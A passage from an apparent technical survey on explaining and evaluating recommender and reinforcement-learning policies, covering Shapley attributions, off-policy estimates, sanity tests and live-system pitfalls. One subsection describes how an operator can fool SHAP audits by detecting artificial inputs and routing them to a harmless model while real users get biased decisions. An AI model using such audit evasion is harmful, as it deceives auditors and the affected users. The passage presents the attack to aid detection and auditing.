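Estimating what would happen if the app lost F for the whole session requires a weight for every decision. If an app made ten decisions per session and each state were drawn independently with the shares in the example, the average squared weight of a session would be about 2,000, so 10,000 logged sessions would give an estimate about as precise as one from five unweighted sessions. The mix of states would also change, because a policy that guesses F from the hour leads users to different states. In those states, the hour may predict F better or worse than it does in the log.

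### Finding the decisions where two policies differ

An evaluation of a new policy gives one number, and an engineer will usually want to know which decisions account for it. Lee (2022), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents by Policy Comparison*, looks for the single state where a change of policy matters most. The agent follows its own policy until it first reaches a state *s*, and from then on it either continues or switches for good to another policy. The impact of *s* is the difference this makes to the expected return from the start:

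$$I(s)=V_{\text{continue}}(s_0)-V_{\text{switch at }s}(s_0)$$

The explanation gives the state with the largest impact. Lee computes impact from occupancy frequencies, the discounted number of times the agent is expected to be in each state before and after the switch. A large difference in a state the agent rarely reaches therefore has little impact.

Lee tested the measure on a grid of 4 by 3 squares with a reward of +1 at the goal and −1 at a lava square. Each move has a reward of −0.04 and goes sideways a fifth of the time. The optimal policy takes the safe route, and the alternative takes the shortest path. The largest impact, 0.029, is at the square next to the start on the way to the lava. Comparing action values instead gives the largest difference at a square closer to the lava, where one wrong move lowers the expected return by 0.066.

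In the thesis's figures, the two policies' state values differ by 0.081 at that same square near the lava and by 0.191 at the square next to the start, which the impact measure selected. This contradicts Lee's claim that the difference is largest at the square near the lava. The test therefore shows that impact can disagree with action values, but not that it improves on comparing state values.

The other test is blackjack, where the alternative policy is the dealer's rule of drawing until the hand reaches at least 17. The thesis gives the state with the most impact as a player's 16 against a dealer's 10 in one sentence and against a dealer's 5 in another. The 5 is more plausible, because most good strategies draw on 16 against a 10, as the dealer's rule does. From the state with the most impact, the optimal policy wins 42% of games and the dealer's rule wins about 25%.

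The same idea explains why the example app would lose 0.6 minutes by applying the rule "always offer clips" to one decision. In the table, each state's contribution is its difference times its share of visits.

| State (F, E) | Change in minutes | Share of visits | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | +0.6 | 0.4 | +0.24 |
| (1, 0) | +0.6 | 0.1 | +0.06 |
| (0, 1) | −1.8 | 0.1 | −0.18 |
| (0, 0) | −1.8 | 0.4 | −0.72 |

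Most of the loss comes from daytime users who did not finish the last clip. Lee's calculation needs a finite list of states and known transition probabilities. A recommender's operator has neither, so they would have to estimate the contributions from logged data using off-policy evaluation.

### Finding the records an estimate depends on

A few heavily weighted records can determine an off-policy estimate, so it helps to know which ones they are. Gottesman and colleagues addressed this in *Interpretable Off-Policy Evaluation in Reinforcement Learning by Highlighting Influential Transitions* (2020). Lee describes their approach as an influence function that measures the effect of removing a single transition (one logged step from a state to the next).

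In the example log, suppose one of the 100 film visits lasted 40 minutes. Removing that record lowers the self-normalised estimate for the app with neither feature from 7 minutes to 6.83 and raises F's credit by about 0.1. Removing a clip visit of the same length would lower the estimate by only 0.02. The engineer should check the film visit first, for example to find out whether the user was watching or had left the app playing.

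A large influence on the estimate is not enough reason to delete a record. If long film visits really happen, removing them would make films look worse than they are. But an estimate that depends on one visit needs more data, even if that visit is genuine.

### Replaying one session

The estimates so far are averages, but a user or an auditor may ask about one visit. If the app offered a clip and the user watched for 15 minutes, how long would the same user have watched if it had offered a film?

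A structural causal model makes the question precise by treating each event as the result of known causes and unobserved chance factors. The analyst infers the chance factors from what happened, holds them fixed, changes the offer and computes the new result. Oberst and Sontag proposed this kind of approach for off-policy evaluation in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models* (2019).

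The answer depends on why the analyst assumes the user watched for 5 minutes more than the average clip visit. If the user had time to spare, the extra 5 minutes would probably carry over to a film, which would have led to 9 minutes of viewing, so the clip gained 6. If this clip happened to appeal to the user, the extra minutes would not carry over, and the best guess for a film is the average of 4 minutes, so the clip gained 11.

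Neither logs nor a randomised test can show which assumption is right, because each visit shows the reaction to only one item. Both assumptions fit the same averages after clips and films and give the same estimates for any policy. Evidence that the user had a free evening would make the first answer more plausible, but it would not show what that user would have done if shown the other item.

### Separating skill from luck

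*Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (Li, Lee and Bareinboim, 2026) combines replays of this kind with Shapley values. The players are the actions in one session instead of the features of one state. To find the value of a subset of the actions, the method replays the session in a simulator with those actions drawn from a baseline policy. The subset's value is the actual return minus the average return in these replays. The actions' Shapley values add up to the actual return minus the average return when the baseline policy chooses every action.

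The replay keeps each logged reward and next state as long as the state and action match the original session. If either differs, the simulator draws new ones. This rule follows from assuming that luck is independent for every combination of state and action, the same assumption that gives the answer of 4 minutes for the film. Li and colleagues point out that the assumption only selects one of the causal models that fit the decision process, without restricting the process itself.

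In the main illustration, the first action picks one of two branches. On the skill branch, the last action decides whether the reward is 1 or 0, and on the luck branch, a coin toss decides. Suppose an agent that chooses at random takes the skill branch and wins in a session with only those two actions. Its return of 1 is 0.5 above the average, and the two actions share the credit for that 0.5. Redrawing the last action lowers the return by 0.5 on average, redrawing the first lowers it by 0.25, and redrawing both lowers it by 0.5. The Shapley values are therefore 0.375 for the last action and 0.125 for the first.

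The paper reports that the last action gets no credit on the luck branch, as it should. This seems to be true only on average. If the coin toss comes after the last action, the replay tosses a new coin whenever that action changes. Under the published rules, the last action would then get about +0.19 in a session where the toss was won and −0.19 in one where it was lost, so an explanation of a single winning session could credit an action that made no difference.

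Li and colleagues use the credits mainly to train agents. They replace the ordinary rewards with the credits and prove that this doesn't change the best policy. They compare the resulting method, φ-PPO, with two standard training algorithms, PPO and REINFORCE, and with several earlier ways of assigning credit.

- In a 100-step version of the skill and luck task, several rivals did as well or better when the rewards had no added noise. With a noise level of 3, φ-PPO did best, and both PPO and REINFORCE failed.
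- In another 100-step task, only the first action mattered and every reward was noisy. φ-PPO found the best policy in all runs, REINFORCE in about 58% and PPO in about 5%.
- In the Combinatorial Lock, the agent must make up to 25 correct moves in a row while each step offers a smaller immediate reward for giving up. Every rival had collapsed at 15 moves. φ-PPO kept working at longer lengths, but only when it also replayed the sessions with the largest credits more often, and its performance fell at the longest ones.

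Replays take simulation time. With one replay per session, φ-PPO needs twice as many steps per session, but in the skill and luck task it learned fast enough to need less simulation in total. In the lock task, which took 16 replays per session, φ-PPO needed fewer sessions but not less simulation in total.

One test of the credits as explanations uses a maze called DoorKey, where the agent fetches a key, opens a door and reaches a goal in 13 steps. With a random baseline, nearly every step receives similar credit, because one mistake can spoil the plan. With a baseline that walks straight towards the goal and ignores walls, the moves after the door receive almost no credit, and the credit goes to picking up the key, opening the door and some of the steps in the first room. Picking up the key brings no reward of its own but receives about as much credit as opening the door. The choice of baseline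 matters as much here as the choice of reference population does for features.

None of these tasks involves a recommender, where two of the method's requirements would be hard to meet. The method needs a simulator that can return to an earlier state and try again. Real users can't be reset this way, so the credits would depend on a model of users. The method also assumes that luck doesn't carry over between steps, but a user with a free evening is likely to watch for longer after every recommendation. The method could then credit the app for the effect of the user's spare time.

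## Testing an attribution and recognising a misleading one

An attribution can mislead its reader because of a calculation error, such as using too small a sample, or because the characteristic function doesn't match the reader's question. A mismatch can mislead even when the analyst has followed every formula correctly. Four common tests catch calculation errors better than they catch a mismatch.

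### Recomputing with other samples and reference populations

The easiest test is to run the attribution again on a different random sample. If the analyst estimates the behaviour credits for state (1,1) from 100 logged visits instead of the exact shares, the hour's credit of 0.12 has a 95% margin of error of about ±0.04. With 10,000 visits, the margin is ±0.004. If repeated runs give similar credits, the sample is probably large enough. But more data only brings the estimate closer to 0.12, even though the policy doesn't use the hour.

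The analyst can also change the reference population. In the example, comparing the evening user only with other evening visits gave F all the credit. Each attribution is right for its own comparison, so a different result isn't a failed test. The analyst should present a finding as general only if it holds for every population the reader might have in mind.

Operators retrain recommenders often, and retraining can change the credits even when the recommendations stay nearly the same. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete for a single model whose training features are correlated. In one example, 20 models are trained with only the random seed changed, and SHAP can rank income first in about half of them and the debt-to-income ratio first in the rest. SHAP describes each model correctly, but the models differ. The example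 app has the same problem if only (1,1) and (0,0) occur. Marginal credit then depends on which feature the app uses, while conditional credit is stable but leaves the two features tied.

The analyst might also change the state slightly and expect a similar attribution. According to *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026), SHAP can guarantee this similarity only under restrictive assumptions, including that the model is smooth. A policy that always picks the item with the highest action value isn't smooth, because a tiny change in the state can switch its choice between two nearly equal items. An attribution of the choice should then change abruptly too. An attribution of the difference between the two items' action values is easier to test this way, because that difference usually changes gradually.

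### Removing the features with the most credit

If an attribution identifies the features behind a choice, removing those features should change the choice. The result depends on what the analyst puts in their place, as state (1,1) shows:

| Replacement for the removed feature | Probability of clip without F | Probability of clip without E |
|---|---|---|
| The opposite value | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| A value from any visited state | 0.5 on average | 0.9 |
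| A value from a visited state with the same other feature | 0.74 on average | 0.9 |

F has the most credit, and removing it lowers the probability in every row, so the attribution passes the test. But in the last row, the clip is still the more likely offer because the hour predicts F fairly well. An analyst who checked only whether the top item changed would wrongly conclude that F didn't matter. Removing one feature at a time also misses substitutes, such as the two cooking videos that could each trigger the same recommendation.

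Removal can also change a recommendation only because the edited history is unlike any in the policy's training data, as may happen if an analyst blanks out ten of a user's last twelve videos. Removing the same number of low-credit videos provides a control, which Nguyen and colleagues included in their film test. The control is imperfect if the high-credit videos are also the most recent, because one edited history may then differ more from the training data than the other.

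The test is circular if it uses the same blank value as the attribution. A video might receive high credit only because blanking it makes the recommender's output erratic. Blanking it again in the test would produce the same output and appear to confirm the credit. Repeating the test with values from real histories helps to detect this.

### Randomising the model

An attribution should change when the model does. To check this, the analyst replaces the trained policy's weights with random numbers and recomputes the credits. Adebayo and colleagues published sanity checks of this kind in 2018 for saliency maps, which highlight influential parts of an image.

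If the randomised policy offers a clip with probability 0.5 in every state, every behaviour credit must be zero. Exact Shapley values always pass this test because they depend only on the policy's outputs and the reference population. The test therefore mainly finds software faults, such as a program that has loaded the wrong model or an outdated explanation network.

The analyst should compare signed credits, not just rankings. Suppose the randomised policy ignored the hour and offered a clip with probability 0.3 when F = 1 and 0.6 when F = 0. Under conditional removal, the credits in (1,1) would change from 0.28 and 0.12 to −0.105 and −0.045. Both signs reverse, but F still ranks first with 70% of the total.

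For outcome attributions, the analyst can shuffle the returns instead of the weights. Randomly reassigning the 1,000 logged returns in state (1,1) among the visits would give clips and films the same viewing time on average, so the outcome credits should be close to zero. With the same assumed spread of viewing times as before, F's credit would usually fall within ±0.31 minutes and the hour's within ±0.13. The real credits of 1.68 and 0.72 are far outside these ranges, so the log shows that the choice of item matters. However, the hour's credit passes this test as easily as F's, even though the policy ignores the hour.

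### Planting a known rule

In a simulator, the analyst can write the policy by hand and check whether the attribution recovers its rule. In the example app, marginal removal passes this test, but conditional removal fails because it credits the hour, which the policy doesn't use. Conditional removal also credits the unused distances in the road-sign example from Beechey and colleagues. These failures aren't calculation errors, so the analyst has to decide beforehand whether the attribution should recover the inputs the policy uses or the information those inputs carry.

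The best way to test an attribution method against a known rule is to write the rule into the recommender's policy. Suppose the analyst instead programs simulated users to prefer films in the evening, trains a recommender on them and finds that the attribution gives the hour of day no credit. The attribution may have missed the preference, or the recommender may never have learned it.

An easy test, such as the advertising study with its independent features, can make a method look better than it is. A harder test would include features that matter only in combination, features that can replace each other, and an unused feature correlated with a used one.

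*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which a correctly calculated attribution can look wrong. The output is the product of several independent features, each with an average of zero. If three features have the values 10, 1 and 0.1, the output is 1 and each feature receives a third of the credit. They share it equally because the expected output is zero until all three values are known, so no feature contributes more than another to any subset.

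### Whether the axioms serve the reader

Kumar and colleagues use the product to argue that the Shapley value's additivity axiom, a part of linearity, suits models that add their features' effects but not models that multiply them. But symmetry and efficiency require equal shares even without additivity, because the characteristic function treats all three features alike. The example is therefore better evidence against that characteristic function than against the Shapley value.

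More broadly, they assume that an explanation should have a clear meaning and serve the purpose it was requested for. On clarity of meaning, they object to marginal removal because it creates unrealistic inputs. They object to conditional removal because it needs extra modelling and its credits depend on which redundant features the analyst includes.

The example app shows how. Suppose the state also contains a night-mode flag that always equals E. The policy ignores the flag, so every recommendation stays the same. In state (1,1), the new credits are

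$$\phi_F=\tfrac13(0.9-0.5)+\tfrac23(0.9-0.74)=0.24$$

$$\phi_E=\phi_{\text{flag}}=\tfrac13(0.74-0.5)=0.08$$

F's credit falls from 0.28 to 0.24, while the combined credit of the hour and its copy rises from 0.12 to 0.16. Two auditors with different lists of features could therefore report different results for the same policy.

One proposed repair, asymmetric Shapley values, counts only orders in which causes become known before their effects. If the hour controls night mode, the night-mode flag receives no credit. The other credits here still differ from those computed without the flag, although Kumar and colleagues state that they would be the same. The hour comes before the flag in three orders, and if these count equally, F still receives 0.24 and the hour 0.16. The repair also requires causal knowledge that an operator may not have.

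Kumar and colleagues note that people usually want to know why one thing happened instead of another. A Shapley attribution compares the output with an average, which may not match any situation the reader expected. This objection also applies to a recommender when a user asks why a clip appeared instead of a film, but an analyst can largely address it by attributing the difference between the two items' scores.

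Kumar and colleagues also discuss a beetle that grows long wings at a certain temperature if it has either of two mutations. People prefer temperature as the explanation because it was necessary, while neither mutation was, and Kumar and colleagues consider this preference at odds with dividing the credit. If a cause left out of a coalition is treated as absent, the Shapley values give temperature two thirds of the credit and each mutation a sixth. Temperature still ranks first, in line with the preferred explanation, although the division adds detail that people may not want.

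### When an irrelevant feature ranks first

In *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability*, Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) use logic to define which features matter to an output. A set of features is sufficient if fixing their values guarantees the output, whatever values the other features take. A feature is relevant if it belongs to a sufficient set that would stop being sufficient if any feature were removed. Huang and Marques-Silva prove that, for any number of features from four up, an irrelevant feature can have the largest absolute Shapley value.

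One of their functions works as a rule for a video app that offers a documentary only in the evening, and only if the user finished exactly two of the last three videos. A user who has finished all three opens the app in the evening and gets no documentary. Finishing all three guarantees this result at any hour. The hour is irrelevant because no minimal sufficient set includes it.

Huang and Marques-Silva treat all 16 combinations of the four features as equally likely. The probability of a documentary then depends on how many of the finished videos are known and whether the hour is known:

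| Finished videos known | Hour unknown | Hour known | Increase from knowing the hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3/16 | 3/8 | 3/16 |
| 1 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Across all orders, the hour is equally likely to follow zero, one, two or three of the videos. Its credit is therefore the average of the last column:

$$\phi_{\text{hour}}=\tfrac14\left(\tfrac3{16}+\tfrac14+\tfrac14+0\right)=\tfrac{11}{64}\approx0.17$$

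The four credits must add up to 0 − 3/16, so each video receives about −0.12. The hour has the largest credit in absolute value, although changing the hour alone could not have led the recommender to suggest a documentary.

The attribution is a reasonable account of how this case differs from the average, because documentaries are more common in the evening. But it is misleading for a user who wants to see a documentary, because leaving one of the videos unfinished would have led to a documentary being recommended, while coming back in the morning would not. The objection therefore also applies to a recommendation policy whenever a reader takes a feature's large credit to mean that changing the feature would change the recommendation.

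A relevant feature can also receive no credit. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, give an example with two yes-or-no features. The output is 1 whenever the first feature is 1. When the first is 0, the output is 1.5 if the second is 1 and −0.5 if it is 0. When both features are 1, only a change to the first can alter the output. But learning the first feature raises the expected output by 0.25 if the second is unknown and lowers it by 0.25 if the second is known. These changes average to zero, so the first feature receives no credit, while the second receives 0.25. They also report similar failures in continuous models, which answers the criticism that such cases arise only with yes-or-no inputs.

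These proofs do not show how common the problem is. For four yes-or-no features, the 2023 paper proves that an irrelevant feature receives some credit in at least about 250 of the 65,536 possible functions, though the true number may be much higher. According to the paper, NeurIPS 2023 did not accept it. *Communications of the ACM* accepted an extensively revised version of a companion paper, *Explainability is NOT a Game* (Marques-Silva and Huang, 2023).

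Later work in this line makes a narrower claim. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) attributes the problem only to the characteristic function and defends the use of Shapley values themselves. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) also notes that the uniqueness proof for SHAP takes the characteristic function as given. *The Explanation Game* (2025) proposes a new characteristic function, which equals 1 if a subset of features is sufficient for the output and 0 otherwise. With this function, each finished video in the documentary example receives 1/3 and the hour receives 0. In state (1,1), F receives 1 and E receives 0 if "sufficient" means that the clip remains the more likely offer.

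The new credits no longer show how strongly the policy prefers an item, because a probability of 0.51 counts the same as one of 0.9. A single rare exception also makes a set insufficient. To make the calculation practical for complex models, Létoffé and colleagues check sufficiency only against a sample of inputs. In a recommender's log, a single unusual video might seem sufficient for the recommendation because it occurs in only one user's history.

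They compared the new scores with those from the SHAP software on 11 datasets, measuring how closely the top of the two rankings agreed on a scale from 0 to 1. Average agreement ranged from 0.00 for images of handwritten digits to 0.84 for a small dataset of irises. Their summary that there is "essentially no correlation" is too strong for the irises. The test also can't show which ranking is more useful, since the two methods measure different things.

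### Inferring what a small change would do

Attributions can mislead even when a model has only one feature. Kumar and colleagues consider the score 2 − (*x* − 1)², where *x* has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The average score is 0, so at *x* = 1 the feature receives a credit of 2. The score peaks at that point, so a higher *x* would lower it. A model with the score 2*x* would also give the feature a credit of 2 at *x* = 1, but a higher *x* would raise that score. A reader can't tell from the credit alone which of the two models produced it.

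Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, generalise this result. They consider attributions that sum to the difference from the average and, for a model without interactions, credit each feature only for its own term. They also assume that the model can take a wide range of shapes, as neural networks can, and that the reference population extends beyond the neighbourhood of the input. Under these conditions, no test that uses only the attribution is guaranteed to do better than random guessing at determining how the model responds to small changes in the input.

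The guarantee concerns the worst case. For one simple family of models, the sign of the credit gives the wrong direction between 25% and 50% of the time. In practice, the results were often close to the worst case. In tests on eight datasets, with ten networks trained on each, SHAP was close to random guessing in almost every experiment, both at predicting whether raising a feature would raise the output and at detecting whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. Methods that use only the model's behaviour near the input sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did well on images.

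The theorem applies only to inputs with more than a few possible values, such as the share of a video watched, so it doesn't apply directly to F or E. It also doesn't cover conditional removal when features are correlated, because the hour can then receive credit without having any effect of its own. Falling outside the theorem doesn't make conditional credits a better guide to what would happen if someone changed the hour.

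Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely and running the model on changed inputs. In their example, the output can't change faster than a known rate, and the analyst wants a 90% chance of detecting a 1% change in output when the inputs change by up to 5%. This takes about 20,000 runs for ten features changing together. The same formula gives five runs for a single feature. The limit on the rate of change may hold for a recommender's scores but not for its top item, which can change abruptly. If a user asks whether finishing fewer cooking videos would change the recommendations, running the policy on such histories is more reliable than reading the sign of an attribution.

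### Hiding a feature on purpose

*Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2019) describes how an operator can exploit the artificial inputs these methods create. The operator trains a detector to tell real inputs from artificial ones, then sends the real inputs to a biased model and the artificial ones to a harmless model. Real people therefore receive biased decisions, while SHAP mostly measures the harmless model. A recommender could use age for every real user but ignore it whenever a history looks artificial. The attack wouldn't work in the example app, because all four combinations of features occur there. But most combinations of long histories and user attributes never occur, so artificial ones can be detected.

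Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues (2025), in *SHLIME*, repeated the original experiment on COMPAS, a dataset about reoffending, and then tested combinations of LIME and SHAP. Some combinations detected the hidden bias substantially better than either method alone. This defence may not last, because an operator who knew about the combination could train a new detector against it.

Conditional removal avoids this attack if the analyst averages the policy's recorded probabilities over real visits. The operator can't change those probabilities without also changing what users see. But adding redundant features is a simpler way to manipulate conditional credits. If the example app had five identical copies of the hour, each would receive only 0.04. An auditor should therefore group features that carry the same information before calculating credits.

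An operator may also be able to evade a test that changes only a user's age and reruns the policy, since a teenager's viewing history on a pensioner's account may look artificial. The auditor can avoid this problem by comparing logged recommendations for real users of different ages with similar histories, but needs to know that the log is complete and comes from the live system.

### Whether attributions help people

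An attribution may pass every technical test without helping anyone predict a recommender's choices or notice its mistakes. Kumar and colleagues summarise several studies of people who used explanations of prediction models, but do not give sample sizes or effect sizes. Kaur and colleagues (2020) observed and surveyed data scientists who used tools including the SHAP package. Many misunderstood what SHAP showed but still relied on it to decide whether a model was ready for use. Weerts and colleagues (2019) found no evidence that SHAP helped people judge whether a prediction was correct.

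Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2018) studied simple, transparent models instead of Shapley values. Participants who could see how a small model worked were better at predicting its output. They were no better at following its advice when doing so would have helped, and they were worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information. A study should therefore measure separately whether people can predict a model and whether they can correct it. In the study by Černý and colleagues, 20 people rated explanations of shop recommendations. Their ratings showed which explanations they liked, but not whether they understood the recommender.

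The choice of test cases also matters, because a study that uses only typical visits could easily miss a misunderstanding. Suppose people see attributions for the example app and then predict whether it will offer a clip or a film. Someone who correctly relies on F would be right 90% of the time. Someone misled by the credit given to the hour, who expects clips in the evening and films at other times, would still be right in 74% of visits drawn from the log. In the two states where F and the hour lead to different predictions, that person would be right only 10% of the time.

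## What the explanations can support in a live system

The example app has one fixed policy, and its table contains everything that affects viewing. In a live system, engineers keep retraining the recommender, other software helps make its decisions, and it influences the people whose behaviour it learns from. An attribution that is correct when the analyst computes it can therefore mislead someone who reads it a month later or applies it to the whole service.

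### When retraining changes the policy

A stored attribution describes one version of the policy. Suppose the example app retrains overnight, and the new version offers clips with probability 0.9 in the evening and 0.1 at other times, whether or not the user finished the last clip. The probability in state (1,1) is still 0.9 and the average over all visits is still 0.5, so the credits add up to 0.40 as before. But under conditional removal, the hour now receives 0.28 and the finished clip 0.12, the reverse of the previous day's credits.

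An operator can best check whether stored credits are out of date by running both versions of the recommender on the same logged states. The two versions agree in 80% of visits and favor opposite items in the other 20%. A weaker check is whether the credits still add up to the gap between the current probability and the current average. Credits that fail this check are out of date, but in this case the outdated credits still pass.

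Besides recomputing the credits after retraining, the operator should label every explanation with its policy version and keep the old versions, because a user or auditor may ask about a recommendation from last month. Athey, Imbens and Ji (2026) remark in *Estimating Causal Effects from Data Generated by Stochastic Algorithms* that providers of language models have kept many old versions available for a time, which is not common practice for recommenders.

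A policy can also change unintentionally. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) studied a short-video platform's campaign to get users to go to bed. Between 1 and 5 a.m., the platform raised the ranking scores of videos in which celebrities encouraged viewers to rest, but only for randomly chosen users. Those users' late-night use rose by 14.75% and their overall use by 2.18% during the campaign week, and the increase lasted for weeks after the boost ended.

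The authors' explanation is that the platform had shown some users too little celebrity content to learn that they liked it. The campaign produced the missing data, and the recommender then showed those users more celebrity content. Because the campaign was randomly assigned, the experiment is direct evidence that it raised use, but the authors infer the change in policy from what users saw and did afterwards. If they are right, an attribution from the week before the campaign no longer described the recommender's policy after it.

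### When the app shapes its own reference population

Credits can change even without retraining, because recommendations affect what people do next. Suppose the example policy stays the same, but months of clips lead more people to finish them, raising the share of visits with F = 1 from 50% to 70%. The association between finished clips and the evening remains as strong as before. The average probability of a clip then rises to 0.66, and in state (1,1), F's conditional credit falls from 0.28 to 0.16 and the hour's from 0.12 to 0.08.

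The app treats this user as it did before. The credits are smaller because the user is now closer to the average user. If the app steered everyone into (1,1), both credits would be zero, and a reader might conclude there was nothing to explain.

This problem shows up as an average that drifts while the version number stays the same. An analyst can report the credits twice, once against current visits and once against a fixed population, which could come from an earlier period or from users who receive less personalised recommendations. The experiment in *Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (2025) created such a group by replacing treated users' embeddings with those of randomly chosen users from the control group. Histories from this group would still reflect the platform's algorithm, but not its response to each person.

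### When another stage made the decision

After retrieval and ranking, most large recommenders apply business rules and sometimes add a random item to learn how people react. An attribution of the ranker explains only the ranking step. If a user asks why the app never offers documentaries, the reason might be that retrieval never passes any to the ranker, even though the ranker would score them highly.

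Retrieval should be checked separately. Chapagain proves that engineers who choose a candidate generator by its own score, ignoring what the ranker could do with the items it retrieves, can lose as much as the largest possible reward.

One sign is an item missing from the candidate lists. Another is a difference between the ranker's probabilities and how often people see each item. Suppose licensing rules remove the film in a fifth of visits to (1,1). The app then offers a clip in 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 = 92% of those visits instead of 90%. The difference would be barely detectable in a log of 1,000 visits but clear in a log of 10,000.

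The operator should log the candidate list, every removal by a rule, the ranker's probabilities and whether the final item came from exploration. Some of this data may already exist, since Athey and colleagues say that multi-stage systems often record candidates they did not show. With these logs, the analyst can identify the stage that excluded an item, or treat the whole pipeline as the policy and run it on altered inputs. For comparisons of whole pipelines, Chapagain recommends reporting any change in how often the policy uses each generator, along with the usual checks on the weights.

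The explanation for a random choice should include the fact that it was random. One in ten users in (1,1) sees a film. The film's credits there are −0.28 for F and −0.12 for the hour, so the features explain why a film was unlikely, but a user who sees one does so because of the random draw.

### When the log leaves out a cause

If the log leaves out something that affects both what the system offers and what the user views, the value estimate will be biased, and so will every attribution based on it.

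Suppose half the visits to (1,1) are on Wi-Fi, and people on Wi-Fi watch for six minutes longer than people on mobile data, whatever the app offers. Under a rule that favours large downloads on Wi-Fi, the app offers a film with probability 0.15 on Wi-Fi and 0.05 on mobile data. The log doesn't record the connection type.

| Connection | Film offers per 1,000 visits | Minutes after film | Clip offers per 1,000 visits | Minutes after clip |
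|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wi-Fi | 75 | 7 | 425 | 13 |
| Mobile data | 25 | 1 | 475 | 7 |
| Average in the log | | 5.5 | | 9.8 |
| True average over all visits | | 4 | | 10 |

The clip's lead appears to be 4.3 minutes when it is 6, so F's outcome credit comes out at 1.21 minutes instead of 1.68, and the hour's at 0.52 instead of 0.72. The usual checks on the log don't reveal the error, because films still make up 10% of offers and the weights average 1. More records would make these estimates more precise without correcting them.

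Comparing the two groups on something the offer can't have affected may reveal the problem. If people who were offered films had also watched for longer the day before, the groups differed before the app made its choice. Finding no difference is weaker evidence that the groups were alike, because they could differ in some other way.

Athey and colleagues propose a remedy for systems that choose partly at random. For each visit, the system logs one item it could have shown but didn't, and how likely that item was relative to the one it showed. Chance decides which item in the pair the user sees, regardless of any hidden cause that put the two items together. In the example, each Wi-Fi record would carry odds of 0.85 to 0.15 and each mobile record 0.95 to 0.05. Weighting each record by the inverse of the probability of the item shown gives 10 minutes for clips and 4 for films, even though no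 one recorded the connection type.

With only two items, this amounts to logging the correct propensity. The gain is greater in a large catalogue, where, according to the paper, firms don't routinely log propensities because they take a lot of computation. The method estimates the effect of items as the system selects them. If funny videos also tend to be short, it measures the effect of funny, short videos.

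Researchers can also check estimates from ordinary logs by randomising changes to recommendations. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025) describes a five-week test at Netflix with eight groups of about a million users each. In each group, the service replaced some randomly chosen titles with more titles of one kind, such as a language or a format. Netflix ran the test to check whether a model fitted to everyday variation in recommendations captured their causal effect.

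### Whether the policy met a preference or changed it

Users in (1,1) might watch for 10 minutes after a clip because they have always liked clips, or because a year of clips has left them with less patience for films. The log, the policy and every credit would be the same in both cases. A higher estimated return wouldn't show which explanation is right either, since a policy can raise viewing time by finding what people like or by changing what they like.

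In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) showed how the two can differ. Their simulated users gradually adopt preferences that suit the content they expect to see. The table compares a recommender optimized for immediate engagement with two trained by reinforcement learning for long-term engagement, one of which is penalized for shifting users' preferences. Each row uses a different set of preferences to value the items users chose.

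| Preferences used to value the items | Immediate engagement | Reinforcement learning | Reinforcement learning with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those users had at the time | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Those users started with | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Those users would have had with random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

An ordinary estimate of the return covers only the top row, where reinforcement learning without a penalty looks best. But that method's recommendations had almost no value when judged by users' initial preferences.

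The lower rows require measurements that a normal log doesn't contain. In the simulation, the researchers could look up users' true preferences. To work from logs, they had to assume how people choose among items given their preferences, and to predict what people would have come to like under a random recommender. Their learned model ranked the policies correctly but overestimated how well the harmful one would do. It estimated a total of 7.17 across the three measures for a policy trained on the model's simulated users without a penalty, when the true total was 3.36.

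The experiment shows that reinforcement learning can shift preferences in this way, but not how often it does. The simulation was designed to make users with certain preferences easier to predict, which rewarded the recommender for moving people towards those preferences. According to the paper, nobody had yet measured how much harmful influence of this kind occurs in practice.

Newer evidence comes from real users, though it concerns political attitudes rather than tastes in content. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned active American users of X to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks in 2023, and 4,965 of them completed the study. Among the roughly 1,200 who had previously used the chronological feed, switching to the algorithm raised engagement by 0.14 standard deviations and moved views on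 policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. Partisanship and hostility between parties didn't change significantly. Switching from the algorithmic to the chronological feed had no comparable effect.

The paper's explanation for the asymmetry is that the algorithm led people to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following after it was turned off. Evaluating a policy by removing part of it can therefore be misleading, because a service's current users have already been exposed to its recommendations. A test that starts with them can find no effect even if the earlier influence was real.

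X's logs would have shown the rise in engagement but not the change in opinion. To measure the change in opinion, the researchers surveyed participants before and after. They also used a browser extension to record the first 100 posts in some participants' feeds, and collected lists of the accounts that 2,387 participants followed. They did all this without X's cooperation.

Ratings, too, are an imperfect measure of preference, because a like that follows a recommendation may partly reflect the recommendation. In the laboratory study *Inferring trust in recommendation systems from brain, behavioural, and physiological data* (2025), people rated songs after seeing whether a system expected them to like each one. These predictions changed their ratings of songs they already liked or disliked, depending on how much they trusted the system.

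The choice between "met" and "changed" also leaves out discovery. According to *How do you know you won't like it if you've (never) tried* (2026), people often discover what they like by trying it, and what they learn depends on which things they have experienced together. Someone who only watches clips in the evening can't easily tell whether they enjoy the clips or just having the evening off. Luo and colleagues interpret the effect of the sleep campaign as people discovering a taste they already had for celebrity videos. That is plausible, but viewing data alone would look much the same if the campaign had created the taste.

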